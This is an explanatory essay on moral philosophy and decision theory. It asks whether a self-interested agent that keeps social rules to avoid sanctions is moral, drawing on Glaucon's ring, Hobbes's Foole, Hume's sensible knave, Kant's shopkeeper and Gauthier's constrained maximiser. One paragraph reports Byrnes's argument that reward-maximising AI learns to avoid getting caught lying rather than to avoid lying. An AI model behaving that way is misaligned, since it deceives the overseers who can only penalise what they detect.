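# Can a rational agent that follows social rules be told apart from a selfish or sociopathic one?

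## The agent in question and what adding a social rule changes

Ethics studies both what people ought to do and why they do it. These questions need separate answers for an agent that pursues its own rewards, predicts how others will react to each thing it might do, and follows its society's rules when breaking them would leave it worse off. ("Agent" here means anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person.) Such an agent and a clever sociopath, in the everyday sense of the word, may both pay their debts and tell the truth all their lives. Philosophers disagree about whether the rule-following agent lacks something that a moral person has, and those who think it does disagree about what is missing.

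A social rule here is a shared standard whose violation other people disapprove of or punish. A sanction is any penalty they impose for the violation, from a cold look to a prison term. "Return lost property" is a useful example because people often find a wallet when no one else is around.

### How the agent chooses

Economists and philosophers usually describe such an agent with decision theory, which models a choice as the product of what the agent values and what it believes. Each possible outcome of an act gets a number, its utility, for how much the agent values it. Multiply each utility by the probability of that outcome, add up the results, and the total is the act's expected utility:

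EU(act) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …

The agent picks the act with the highest expected utility. Thoma's *Decision Theory* uses the example of choosing whether to spend a year living on a boat. Suppose the boat has an even chance of being seaworthy, and the agent values a year on a sound boat at 200, a year on an unsound one at 20 and a year at home at 100. The expected utility of living on the boat is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which is higher than 100, so the agent chooses the boat. Thoma points out that an act reached by habit or rule of thumb, without calculation, still counts as rational by this standard if it had the highest expected utility.

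Decision theory requires only that an agent's preferences be consistent. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. A trader could swap its A for B and its B for C, charge a small fee to swap C back to A, and repeat this until the agent ran out of money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents this "money pump" as an argument for ruling out such cycles. But an agent that enjoys other people's grief, and always ranks more grief above less, has no cycle in its preferences, so it meets the requirement. The encyclopedia calls decision theory a minimal account of rationality that sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate.

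Expected utility theory does not assume that agents are selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the belief that it does as a common misconception, which it traces to the many economic models that use selfish preferences. A nurse who wants her patients to recover and a swindler who wants their savings can both maximise expected utility perfectly.

### The wallet

An agent finds a wallet in the street. Keeping it is worth g = 100 to the agent. There is a chance p that someone finds out, and in that case the agent loses F = 400 in all: it hands back the 100 and pays another 300 in fines, embarrassment and lost trust. Returning the wallet leaves the agent where it started, at 0. Keeping it has an expected utility of

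(1 − p) × 100 + p × (100 − 400) = 100 − 400p

or, in letters, g − pF. So the agent returns the wallet only if pF exceeds g, which with these numbers means only if p is above 0.25. Under a street camera, where p might be 0.4, keeping the wallet has an expected utility of −60 and the agent hands it in. In an alley where p is 0.1 the figure is +60, and the agent walks off with the money.

The 100 and the 400 come from the gambles this agent will accept. This is the usual way to measure utilities, due to Frank Ramsey and later to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If the agent finds a gamble with a three-quarters chance of getting away with the wallet and a one-quarter chance of discovery exactly as good as walking on, then discovery must be three times as bad for it as success is good (−300 against +100). The threshold of 0.25 and the ratio of the utilities therefore express the same fact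 about the agent.

Numbers obtained in this way describe only one agent's preferences. According to the encyclopedia, comparing them between people requires further assumptions, so they alone don't show whether the agent's 100 outweighs the owner's loss. So far, the calculation includes the owner only as someone who might call the police.

The economics of crime uses the same calculation. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what he could get by using his time and resources in other ways. Becker concluded that some people become criminals because their benefits and costs differ from other people's, not because their basic motivation does. On that view, the man who hands in the wallet under the camera and the man who pockets it in the alley may well have the same motives. A society can get more wallets returned by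 putting up more cameras or raising the penalty (at F = 800 the threshold falls to 0.125), without needing to change what people want.

### Three places to put the rule

Now suppose that someone wants to add "return lost property" to this agent. There are at least three places to put it.

The rule can be added as information about sanctions. The agent learns that neighbours shun thieves and courts fine them, and it revises only p and F. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), early rational-choice models of social norms worked this way, with people complying because complying benefits them once they count the approval and disapproval of others. But people often keep following a norm when they are completely anonymous and have almost no chance of being caught, which fear of sanctions cannot explain. Lahno goes further in *Norms as Equilibria* and concludes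 that a pure rational-choice framework seems unable, in principle, to account fully for the motivating power of norms.

Another place for the rule is inside the agent, as a cost c that it feels even when nobody sees. It then returns the wallet if pF + c exceeds g. With c = 80 the threshold drops from 0.25 to 0.05, and with c above 100 the agent returns this wallet even when discovery is impossible. Sociologists in the tradition of Talcott Parsons call the process behind this internalisation: through upbringing, people come to feel guilt or shame at the prospect of breaking the rule. Becker's model has room for it too, since he counted a person's willingness to commit an illegal act among the influences on crime and allowed that education might increase "law-abidingness". Decision theory has no difficulty with c either. The description of an outcome can include how it came about, so "100 richer"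 and "100 richer by keeping another person's money" may carry different utilities. (Some philosophers would add that c is then a selfish motive like any other, being the agent's own, which is a separate dispute.)

Much depends on what c consists of. It might be distress at the thought of the owner's next week without money, a dread of being scolded that is left over from childhood and involves no thought of the owner, or something closer to habit. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri holds that people learn cooperative norms in small groups, where others notice cheating and retaliate, and then follow them by default in new situations until they would plainly lose too much by doing so. An agent that experiences c as mere discomfort can also easily avoid it by staying out of situations where the rule applies, for example by crossing the road so as not to see the wallet. The Stanford Encyclopedia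 of Philosophy cites Colin Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone so that nobody could oblige them to share the catch.

The last option is to make the rule a constraint, which removes "keep it" from the available acts and lets the agent maximise over the rest. The size of g then stops mattering, and the agent returns a wallet holding a fortune as surely as one holding a bus ticket. This comes nearest to what people mean by respect for rules, a readiness to follow a rule because it is the rule. But constraints fit badly with risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an absolute ban on killing the innocent. Many ordinary acts carry a minute chance of doing so, and a ban that outranks every other consideration would count against all of them. Similarly, anyone who takes a black umbrella from a crowded stand runs a small risk of taking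 someone else's. If the constraint covers every such risk, the agent has to leave without an umbrella. If it covers only risks above a certain level, somebody has to choose the level, which brings back the weighing that the constraint was meant to exclude.

The table compares the three versions of the agent. In the last row, the wallet holds 1,000 and discovery costs 1,300, which is the 1,000 in the wallet plus the same 300 as before.

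| Situation | Sanctions only | Sanctions plus c = 80 | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in the wallet, p = 0.3 | returns it | returns it | returns it |
| 100 in the wallet, p = 0.1 | keeps it | returns it | returns it |
| 100 in the wallet, p = 0 | keeps it | keeps it | returns it |
| 1,000 in the wallet, p = 0.3 | keeps it | keeps it | returns it |

An agent that responds only to sanctions is merely prudent. It keeps a rule only when the expected sanction exceeds the gain from breaking it. Learning more about its society makes it better at forecasting but doesn't change its aims. An agent that also feels bad about breaking a rule, or treats the rule as a constraint, will sometimes return a wallet even when it would gain more by keeping it. That alone does not make it moral, because the bad feeling may be something like a phobia, and the agent may have adopted the constraint as a policy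 because people who never steal are trusted with more.

Steven Byrnes raises the same problem about artificial agents in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence. He argues that algorithms designed to find whatever actions maximise an objective turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". In the wallet example, this means the designers wanted c but got pF. This could happen when a system learns from penalties and its overseers can penalise only the lies they detect. His claim covers agents that learn by maximising a numerical reward or that plan towards a goal. He exempts present-day language models, which he thinks get their abilities almost entirely from imitating people. Programmers' experience with reward-maximising systems gives the argument some support, but its conclusion about superintelligence is still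 a forecast.

### Selfish, prudent, sociopathic

People often use these three words for the same character, and they should not.

Prudence means acting well by the standard of one's own long-run interest. It can be demanding, since a person who pays into a pension for forty years gives up many things she wanted at the time. A prudent person can also love her children. Selfishness means giving others no weight, or too little, except as means to one's own interest. A selfish person may be very imprudent, like a gambler who empties a friend's bank account and loses all the money that night.

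The sanctions-only calculation doesn't show whether the agent is selfish, because it leaves open what the 100 is for. A finder might want the money to buy medicine for a sick stranger, and hold back only because he fears the police. He cares about someone else but has no respect for the rule. The usual philosophical example is more extreme. Its agent wants the gain entirely for itself, and other people matter to it only because of what they might do to it.

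"Sociopath" is a loose everyday word, not a formal diagnosis, for someone with psychopathy, a personality pattern marked by callousness, lack of remorse, manipulation and often impulsiveness. *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths* (Lenzen, Donges and colleagues, 2021) traces the modern concept to the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley. In his 1941 book *The Mask of Sanity*, Cleckley described its central features as egocentrism, deceitfulness, an inability to love and an absence of remorse or shame. The psychologist Robert Hare later built the most widely used assessment, a checklist of 20 traits, each scored on a three-point scale. Antisocial personality disorder is a formal diagnosis that overlaps with psychopathy. Lenzen and colleagues note that most people with psychopathy meet the criteria for the disorder, while few people with the disorder meet those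 for psychopathy.

Hare's checklist also includes impulsivity, irresponsibility and poor control of behaviour, which are failures of prudence. The clever sociopath of philosophical argument, who never breaks a rule unless he gains by it, is largely an invention. He combines the callousness of the clinical picture with a self-control that many real psychopaths lack.

### Three questions that run together

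Ask whether the wallet-finding agent is moral, and the answer depends on which of three questions one has in mind.

One question is whether the agent acts rightly. Under the camera it does, because the owner gets her wallet back with the money still in it, and on most views of ethics the finder ought to make that happen. In the alley it acts wrongly, and neither judgment depends on its psychology.

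The agent's motive seems no more moral under the camera than in the alley, since the same calculation produced both acts. A well-meaning finder, on the other hand, may give the wallet to a thief by handing it to the first person who claims it without checking. People's reports of their own motives can be wrong, and not always in a flattering way. Research cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy found that people who return lost wallets often play down their altruism and give a selfish reason instead.

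Whether the agent has any reason to be moral is a further question. Suppose it agrees, in the alley, that keeping the wallet is wrong, but asks why that should matter to it. Philosophers call someone who understands moral claims but is not moved by them an amoralist. Expected utility favours keeping the wallet at p = 0.1, but this shows that keeping it is rational only if nobody can criticise an agent's ends as irrational. Thoma observes that for those who think some ends are irrational in themselves, expected utility theory is at best an incomplete theory of practical rationality. Philosophers who tie all reasons to the agent's own aims will say that this agent has no reason to go back and find the owner. Others think the owner's claim to her wallet gives anyone who picks it up a reason to return it, so they will say that the agent is ignoring a reason it has.

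## The case that weighing one's rewards against others' reactions is not morality

The usual argument that the prudent rule-follower is not moral, even on the days when it hands the wallet in, has four steps:

1. The agent keeps the rule because the expected sanction is larger than the gain from breaking it.
2. Take the sanction away, leave everything else as it was, and the agent breaks the rule.
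3. So the person whom the rule protects never counted in the agent's decision, except as a possible source of trouble.
4. Keeping a rule is moral only if that person, or the rule itself, counts for something in the decision. So this agent's compliance is not moral.

Steps 1 and 2 follow from the definition of the agent. Step 3 does not strictly follow from step 2, and step 4 depends on a view of morality that some philosophers reject. The argument is very old, and its best-known versions differ mainly in how the agent escapes the sanction.

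### The ring, the Foole, the knave and the shopkeeper

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon describes three kinds of goods to Socrates. People want some for their own sake, such as harmless pleasures, and some both for their own sake and for their results, such as health. They choose others, such as physical training or earning money, only for their results. Socrates puts justice in the second group. Glaucon replies that most people put it in the third. As they see it, the best thing is to wrong others without being punished and the worst is to suffer wrong without being able to retaliate, so people who can't be sure of the first agree on laws that rule out both.

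Glaucon argues that people are just only because they have to be. He tells of a shepherd in Lydia who climbs into a chasm after an earthquake and takes a gold ring from a corpse. When the shepherd turns the ring inwards, he becomes invisible. He gets himself sent to court, seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the throne. Glaucon predicts that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, both would behave the same way. If someone had the ring and still left other people's goods alone, onlookers would think him an idiot, though they would praise him to each other's faces.

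Later versions kept this method of holding the agent's desires fixed and removing the risk of discovery. But Glaucon claims that step 2 is true of everybody and concludes that nobody is just willingly, though he says he doesn't believe this and wants Socrates to refute it. The four-step argument uses the ring to tell people apart, which works only if some of them would still act justly while wearing it.

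Glaucon also reverses the test. He imagines a just man whom everyone believes to be wicked, and who is whipped, racked and finally impaled. As long as a man's justice wins him honours, Glaucon says, nobody can know whether he is just for the sake of justice or for the honours. The wallet-finder would fail this test too, since its calculation could never favour honesty if the result was torture and death.

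In *Part I* of Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), a character called the Foole accepts that covenants (binding agreements) exist and that people call it unjust to break them. But he asks whether breaking one might sometimes be reasonable for a man looking after his own good, especially when the prize would put him beyond other people's blame and power. The prize he has in mind is a crown. Hobbes mentions a rule from Coke's commentary on English law under which the rightful heir inherits the crown even if he has been condemned for treason, and the condemnation becomes void when he succeeds. An heir who killed his father for the throne would therefore escape punishment by taking it.

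The Foole turns step 2 from a prediction into advice. Hobbes thinks the advice is bad, because a covenant-breaker survives only through other people's mistakes, which he cannot count on. But Hobbes still agrees with the four-step argument about character, because he doesn't think that keeping covenants out of prudence makes a man just. He writes that an unrighteous man does not become righteous by what he does or avoids doing out of fear, because his will is framed "by the apparant benefit of what he is to do". Such a man's lawful acts make him "guiltless", which Hobbes considers a lesser title than "just".

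Hume gave an everyday version of the case in the *Conclusion* of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). His "sensible knave" agrees that honesty is the best policy as a general rule, but makes exceptions when dishonesty would add to his fortune without doing much damage to society. The agent that returns the wallet under the camera and keeps it in the alley is a sensible knave. Hume confines the problem to justice, which covers matters such as property and keeping promises, because he believes that kindness, good manners and the other virtues benefit the people who have them.

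Hume admits that it is hard to find an answer that would convince the knave. He warns that knaves who plan to cheat in moderation give in to a large temptation and get caught, but a careful knave can include that risk when he estimates his chances. Hume also points to peace of mind and satisfaction with one's past conduct, but these matter only to somebody who would feel bad about cheating. In the wallet example they belong to the inner cost c, which is zero for the knave. Hume seems to see this difficulty, since he says that a man whose heart does not rebel against the knave's maxims has lost "a considerable motive to virtue". On this account the knave lacks a feeling and may have made no mistake in his reasoning.

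The Foole and the knave both end up doing something wrong, but the shopkeeper in Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) does not. He charges everyone the same fair price, even a child who would never notice the difference, because honest dealing is good for trade. The philosopher David Velleman explains Kant's point by comparing a shopkeeper who gives correct change to attract customers with one who would prefer to shortchange them and refrains only because it is forbidden. Both give correct change, but for Kant only the second man's act has moral worth. Kant's reason is that an agent who follows the moral law for some other purpose does so by luck, and the same motive will produce a wrong act when circumstances change.

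Kant therefore finds the fault in the honest act itself. The knave's critics can point to what he stole, but the first shopkeeper may never get a safe chance to cheat. Kant's second shopkeeper need not care about his customers at all, which shows why step 4 has to include "or the rule itself".

### Egoists who cooperate

Soames, in *Is There a Social Science of Morality?*, applies the argument to a whole population of prudent agents. He first imagines a rational being who calculates benefits for himself alone. This being may learn that lying undermines the trust that makes his lie possible, that a shirker asks others to do what he refuses to do, or that his gain will harm somebody. None of these facts is in itself a reason for him to act differently, because none is connected to his goals. A race of such beings might coordinate when it suited them and look cooperative from outside. Soames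 denies that they would be behaving morally, because they would opt out whenever they could enjoy the benefits without doing their share, and because they would lack real affection, loyalty, trust and obligation. The second reason would still apply if they never had a chance to opt out, much as Kant's complaint applies to a shopkeeper who never cheats.

Soames doesn't call these beings irrational. He thinks it plausible that no morality could bind every possible rational agent, so he follows the political scientist James Q. Wilson in looking for one that binds normal human beings. He suggests that children who play and work together grow attached to each other, and come to see breaking the group's rules as an affront to their friends and to the person they want to be. They then honour the rules "even when no one is looking". Soames also lists looking worse to one's friends among the bad consequences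 of breaking a rule. But that is an ordinary sanction, which the wallet-finder already counts, so the friendship and the self-image must explain why people keep the rules when nobody is watching.

*Rationality and Deceit* (Rosas, 2013) offers a more exact test for step 3. It says a preference for another person's welfare is altruistic only if the agent would keep it after finding another way to promote its own welfare. For example, a landlord might want his tenant to stay healthy because sick tenants miss the rent. If he would stop caring about her health once the rent was insured, his preference is not altruistic. This test doesn't require anyone to be invisible, and it can be run on small matters.

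Rosas then asks whether agents without such preferences could keep cooperating. He uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. Many economists expect selfish players to cooperate when they play it repeatedly, because each can punish a cheat in the next round. But every series of rounds ends, and a skilled cheater plans for the last one, cooperating until then and disappearing with the winnings. Rosas identifies this cheater with the Foole and the knave, who also build a reputation for honesty in order to exploit it.

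Rosas imagines three populations. In the first, everybody is selfish and can read everyone else's intentions perfectly. Anyone who means to cheat gets cheated in return, so all cooperate, producing what he calls "a perfect imitation of a moral world". In the second, the agents are still selfish but can read intentions only somewhat better than chance, so each gains by faking an honest intention. As the fakers improve, trusting an honest-looking partner stops being worthwhile and cooperation dies out. Suppose, for illustration, that a successful partnership is worth 3, being cheated 0 and staying out of partnerships 1. A partnership is then worthwhile only if the chance that the partner is honest is above one third. Once practice in deceit pushes the chance below that, everyone stays out. The third population includes a substantial share of agents who value fairness for its own sake and don't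 fake. They can recognise each other often enough to make cooperation worthwhile, and the selfish deceivers live off them.

This is an informal thought experiment, and Rosas says that he ran no simulation. The collapse in the second population depends on deceivers improving faster than the people trying to see through them, which he assumes and doesn't model. Even if Rosas is right, his argument gives a lone knave among fair-minded people no reason to reform, because the knave is one of the parasites and is doing well. If his assumptions hold, Rosas does give a reason to think that prudence alone could not have produced the practice of honesty that the knave exploits.

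### What failing with the ring proves

An agent may break a rule once the sanction is gone and still give the victim some weight. For example, the wallet-finder with the inner cost c = 80 returns the wallet in the alley only because of that cost, since the expected sanction alone is too small to stop it from keeping the money. With the ring, it keeps the wallet and fails Glaucon's test, because 80 is less than the 100 inside.

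So breaking the rule while wearing the ring may show only that a scruple is weak. It shows even less when the prize is a kingdom, as it was for the shepherd, because someone who would take a kingdom might never touch a stranger's wallet. A fairer test keeps the ring but offers a smaller prize. If the wallet holds 10, the agent with the scruple returns it even when unseen, while the agent that responds only to sanctions keeps it, and would keep it for 1, however badly the owner needed the money. Step 3 is true of this second agent, which will break the rule for any gain once it is safe, but not of everyone who would give in to some temptation when unseen.

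A moral person's lapses also come about differently from the knave's. Hobbes says that a righteous man keeps that title after "one, or a few unjust Actions" that come from sudden passion or from a mistake. The knave's policy is to look for exceptions and take them, so when he steals he does what he meant to do all along. A shop assistant who pockets a banknote on a bad day, and is ashamed of it that evening, has acted against a standard she holds. She may even be glad of a camera over the till because it helps her to be the person she wants to be, whereas the knave would welcome one only if it caught his competitors.

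The distinction helps with the worry that the argument sets too high a standard. Given the ring, many decent people would probably sneak into a theatre without paying, and some would do much worse. If failing the test means that a person's ordinary honesty is a sham, hardly anybody is moral. Glaucon makes this claim, but his evidence is a story, and people often keep norms when they are completely anonymous. His brother Adeimantus, who supports his case, makes an exception for anyone with an inborn hatred of injustice or knowledge of the truth about it. It seems more sensible to treat morality as a matter of degree. Someone who would sneak into the theatre but would never hurt anyone to get in has limits that do not come from fear of being caught.

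Some philosophers do set the standard too high. In *The evolution of morality*, Neil Levy holds that the more a person acts for her own benefit, even indirectly, the less her conduct matches what we mean by morality. Taken strictly, this would make a doctor's work less moral if she did it partly for the salary. The four-step argument requires only that she also give some weight to her patients or her duty to them.

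The biologist Richard Alexander would say that decent people are selfish too, but don't know it. As Rosas reports his theory, natural selection made people selfish towards everyone except, perhaps, close relatives. Because conscious liars give themselves away, it also made people believe in their own good nature, and the high value they put on altruism helps hide their selfishness. Rosas argues that this is circular. Hiding selfishness is useful only if others already prefer fair partners, so the preference for fairness must have come before the self-deception that is supposed to explain it. This seems right as a criticism of Alexander's account of where our values come from, but it does not show how many people live up to them.

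### Whether only the act matters

A different reply accepts steps 1 to 3 and rejects step 4. Consequentialists hold that an act's rightness depends on its results, and some conclude that it doesn't depend on the motive. Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), said that someone who saves a drowning man does what is morally right, whether he acts from duty or hopes for a reward. On this view, the wallet-finder under the camera and Kant's first shopkeeper both act rightly. The owner has her money and the child has the correct change, and it's not obvious what else either could ask for.

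A clergyman, J. Llewellyn Davies, objected with the case of a tyrant whose enemy jumps into the sea to escape him. The tyrant rescues the man in order to torture him, and Davies questioned whether that rescue could be right. Mill answered that the tyrant and an ordinary rescuer perform different acts as well as having different motives. The tyrant's act is far worse because pulling the man out is the first step in torturing him. Mill distinguished intention, which is what the agent sets out to do, from motive, which is the feeling that makes him want to do it. He thought that the morality of an act depends entirely on the intention.

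Mill conceded that the motive has a great deal to do with the worth of the agent, which was much of what was in dispute. The four-step argument was about whether a certain kind of agent is moral, and its defenders can agree that the finder should return the wallet whatever his reasons are. A consequentialist also has reason to care about motives, because they affect what people do next. If seven lost wallets in ten lie in places like the alley, the prudent finder keeps seven of them. Anyone who cares about results should therefore prefer a town of people with scruples and want children to grow up with them.

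Mill's answer to Davies also implies that some prudent agents do not act rightly even when they follow the rules. Rosas's cheater is honest for nine rounds in order to steal in the tenth. If the tyrant's rescue is the first step in a torture, those nine rounds are the first steps in a fraud, and the cheater does not act rightly in them. Kant's shopkeeper does act rightly, since he intends only to sell at a fair price and keep his customers. The sensible knave is harder to classify, because he has no particular theft in mind when he pays his debts but is ready to commit one if a safe chance comes along.

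## The case that prudence, fully thought through, is enough

Contractarians would reply that the agent in the four-step argument has not thought far enough ahead. They hold that moral rules are those that self-interested agents would rationally agree to and keep. If they are right, the finder who pockets the money in the alley has misjudged his own interest, and an agent who reasoned better would be honest out of self-interest alone. Contractarians can easily explain why self-interested people would agree to a rule such as "return lost property", but they have more trouble explaining why any of them should keep it when nobody is looking.

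### Hobbes's reply to the Foole

In the chapter of *Leviathan* called *Of Other Laws of Nature*, Hobbes begins his answer to the Foole by saying that there is no valid covenant to break if neither side has any assurance that the other will perform. So the Foole's question arises only when the other party has already performed, or when some power will make him perform.

Hobbes then says we should judge an act by what the agent could foresee. If a man does something likely to destroy him but profits by accident, he was lucky rather than wise. The Foole therefore can't prove his case by pointing to traitors who prospered.

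Hobbes's main argument is about allies. Where people have no common power to fear, nobody can protect himself by his own strength or wit, so everyone needs allies. A man who breaks his covenant shows that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him. A group that unites for defence will accept or keep him only if its members misjudge him, and he can't reasonably stake his safety on their mistakes. Hobbes argues similarly against seizing the crown by rebellion. A rebel can't reasonably expect to succeed, and if he does, he teaches others to take the crown from him in the same way.

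In the wallet example, this amounts to a claim that F, the loss from discovery, is enormous. If losing every ally is worth −100,000 to the agent, a theft that brings in 100 is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below one in a thousand, and thieves can seldom be so sure. Hobbes goes further and says that a man cannot count on other people's errors at all. That seems too strong, since an experienced embezzler may know well how often the auditors come. Hobbes also treats every breach as a declaration, though other people learn nothing from a breach that stays secret.

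The argument is weaker still in a settled society, where a person caught with someone else's wallet pays a fine and keeps most of his friends. Hobbes relies there on the state, which makes people keep their agreements through fear of a punishment greater than what they expect to gain by breaking them. This makes the expected penalty, pF, larger than the gain, g, and the wallet-finder already responds to that.

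### When the same people meet again

Game theorists have made the point about allies more exact. Suppose two traders exchange sealed parcels, and each can send either good merchandise or junk. Each trader's payoff depends on what both of them do:

| | The other is honest | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| You are honest | 3 | 0 |
| You cheat | 5 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, the game Rosas used. Cheating gets you 5 instead of 3 if the other trader is honest, and 1 instead of 0 if he cheats. So two self-interested traders who meet once will both cheat and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by being honest.

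Now let them trade every month, with no fixed last month. Each is honest until the other cheats, and from then on cheats for ever. Let δ be the weight a trader gives to a payoff next month compared with the same payoff now, so that a payoff two months away has a weight of δ², and so on. Lasting honesty is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

A trader who cheats gets 5 once and 1 in every later month, which is worth

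5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiply both by (1 − δ), and honesty turns out to be at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

A trader with a weight δ of 0.8 values lasting honesty at 15 and cheating at 9, so he stays honest. With a weight of 0.3, he values them at about 4.3 and 5.4, so he cheats. The weight reflects both his patience and the chance that there will be a next month. If he values next month's money at 90 per cent of this month's, and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that both traders will still be in business, his δ is 0.72. If he is about to leave town, his δ is close to zero.

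Neither trader needs a conscience. Even punishment is in the punisher's interest, because cheating is the best reply to a trader who is going to cheat every month.

But the traders must be able to notice cheating. Suppose a victim recognises it only with probability d, and otherwise blames the weather and carries on being honest. The condition for honesty becomes d ≥ (1 − δ)/δ. A trader with a weight of 0.8 therefore does better by cheating if the victim recognises fewer than one cheat in four. The series must also have no known last round, because nobody can punish cheating in that round. If both traders know which month will be the last, both will cheat in it. Honesty in the month before would therefore earn no reward, so they will cheat in that month too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month.

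Retaliation is also clumsy in a large group. Gauthier (1983), in *The Incompleat Egoist*, borrows an example in which ten people can each pay $5 for one unit of a public good, and each unit is worth $1 to each of the ten. If everybody pays, everybody is $5 better off. But a person who doesn't pay is $4 better off than if he had paid, whatever the rest do. If the others stop paying to punish him, they also punish one another.

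The same threat can also keep a bad rule in place. Suppose a custom allows one trader to cheat every second month but requires the other always to be honest, and any departure from it sets off permanent cheating. The exploited trader averages 1.5 a month and the privileged one 4. Rebelling would bring the exploited trader only 1 a month in the long run, so he does best to put up with the custom if his weight on the future is above about 0.85. Duelling codes and caste rules can last for similar reasons, because each person fears what the others will do if he refuses to obey. Repetition can therefore explain why prudent people keep a rule, but it doesn't show that they ought to have that rule.

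### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

David Gauthier wanted a reason for honesty that would hold even between people who meet only once. He had thought this impossible in 1967, when he wrote that considerations of advantage could never justify accepting a real disadvantage, but in his 1983 lectures he said he had been wrong. He set out the full theory in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). The philosopher Margaret Moore describes the book's aim as deriving principles of morality, or justice, from a rational and self-interested maximiser of utility. If the derivation works, it is easy to explain why people would obey the principles, because doing so would serve their own interests.

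Gauthier concedes that when two egoists cheat each other, neither makes a mistake. Both do worse than they could have done, but each gave the best reply to the other's choice, and each loses because of what the other did. So Gauthier has to show that the individual egoist loses by being an egoist, not just that everybody would gain if everybody changed.

His answer is that how an agent chooses affects the opportunities it gets. If others can tell that a person will cheat whenever he gains by it, they won't make agreements with him that rely on trust. The cheater makes the most of every situation he is in, but his situations are worse than those open to someone others can trust. The argument doesn't depend on building a reputation over time. Even someone who knew she would face only one prisoner's dilemma in her life would do better in it as a cooperator, provided she met another cooperator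 and each could recognise the other.

Gauthier calls an agent who always picks the act with the highest expected utility a straightforward maximiser. He contrasts this agent with a constrained maximiser, whose definition Mintoff (1993) quotes from the book in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*. A constrained maximiser is willing to do her part in a joint plan if, with everyone following it, she would be no worse off than if everyone maximised individually, and would get close to what a fair bargain would give her. She then does her part if, given how likely the others are to do theirs, she expects to be better off than if nobody cooperated.

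Theories of rational choice rarely make this last comparison. Suppose that everyone in a town is as likely to find a wallet as to lose one. A find is worth 100 to the finder, and a loss costs the owner 150, because the owner has to replace cards and keys as well as the money. If nobody returns wallets, one find and one loss leave a person 50 worse off. Now suppose one resident expects four finders in five to return wallets. If she returns the ones she finds, a find and a loss leave her only 30 worse off on average, so a constrained maximiser returns them. Keeping them would leave her 70 better off on average, and a straightforward maximiser who is safe from discovery would do so. The constrained maximiser still returns them, in the alley or anywhere else, although she would start keeping them if she came to expect that hardly anyone else was returning wallets.

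Gauthier requires bargains to be fair, which is meant to rule out customs like the one that lets a trader cheat every second month. He takes the most that each party could have hoped to gain and works out what fraction of it that party has to give up. He then chooses the bargain that makes the largest of these fractions as small as possible. In the traders' case, both are honest and each gets 3. A constrained maximiser would not accept 1.5 while her partner took 4.

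### How well people have to read each other

The payoffs can be rescaled so that successful cheating is worth 1, mutual cooperation 2/3, mutual cheating 1/3 and being cheated 0. If everyone's disposition is visible, a straightforward maximiser can't fool anybody, so he always gets 1/3. A constrained maximiser gets 2/3 when she meets another constrained maximiser and 1/3 when she doesn't, so she does better on average as long as r, the share of constrained maximisers in the population, is above zero.

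People are not transparent, and Gauthier knew it. His book therefore has a second argument, for people who are "translucent", meaning that others can read their character better than by guessing but not with certainty. It uses r as before and two more probabilities:

- p is the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one takes him for a cooperator, while he recognises what she is and exploits her.

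In all other meetings both sides get 1/3. A constrained maximiser gains an extra 1/3 whenever she cooperates successfully and loses 1/3 whenever somebody exploits her, so her expected payoff is

1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3

A straightforward maximiser gains an extra 2/3 whenever he exploits someone, which gives him

1/3 + 2rq/3

Her payoff is higher than his if rp − (1 − r)q > 2rq. Rearranging gives

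p/q > (r + 1)/r

If half the population are constrained maximisers, p must be more than three times q. Suppose p is 0.6 and q is 0.15. She then expects about 0.41 and he expects about 0.38, so it pays to be constrained. If q rises to 0.3, her payoff drops to about 0.38 and his rises to about 0.43. The threshold also depends heavily on how many cooperators there are:

| Share of constrained maximisers (r) | p must exceed q by a factor of |
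|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 101 |

The ratio is easier to judge if we assume that everyone reads strangers correctly with the same probability a, independently of everyone else. Then p is a² and q is a(1 − a), so p/q is a/(1 − a). If half the population is constrained, people have to read each other correctly more than three times in four for constraint to be worthwhile. If only a tenth is constrained, they have to do so more than eleven times in twelve. The argument therefore gives people a much better reason to remain honest where most others are honest than to become honest where few are. Gauthier accepts that the actual advantage depends on such facts, and claims only that cooperators always have something to gain by making themselves readable and learning to read others.

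Lost wallets are a hard case for this argument, because the stranger who finds your wallet usually knows nothing about your character. The argument fits partnerships, loans and promises better, because there people choose whom to deal with.

The model also has technical faults. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improves it by allowing for accidental exploitation and working out limits on the values of p and q. But he still concludes that it can be defended only for a single agent who joins a population of simple rule-followers. This is because r is fixed in the formula, whereas if everybody chooses a disposition at once, r depends on their choices. Gauthier's complaint against egoists was that they do badly when other people's choices depend on their own. He doesn't explicitly address this objection to his model. Mintoff suggests that he could appeal to a remark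 in the book that the choice between dispositions is only a heuristic device for expressing the requirement that a rational disposition maximise utility. But Mintoff doubts that this would remove the problem, since one would still have to say whether the others' dispositions are fixed.

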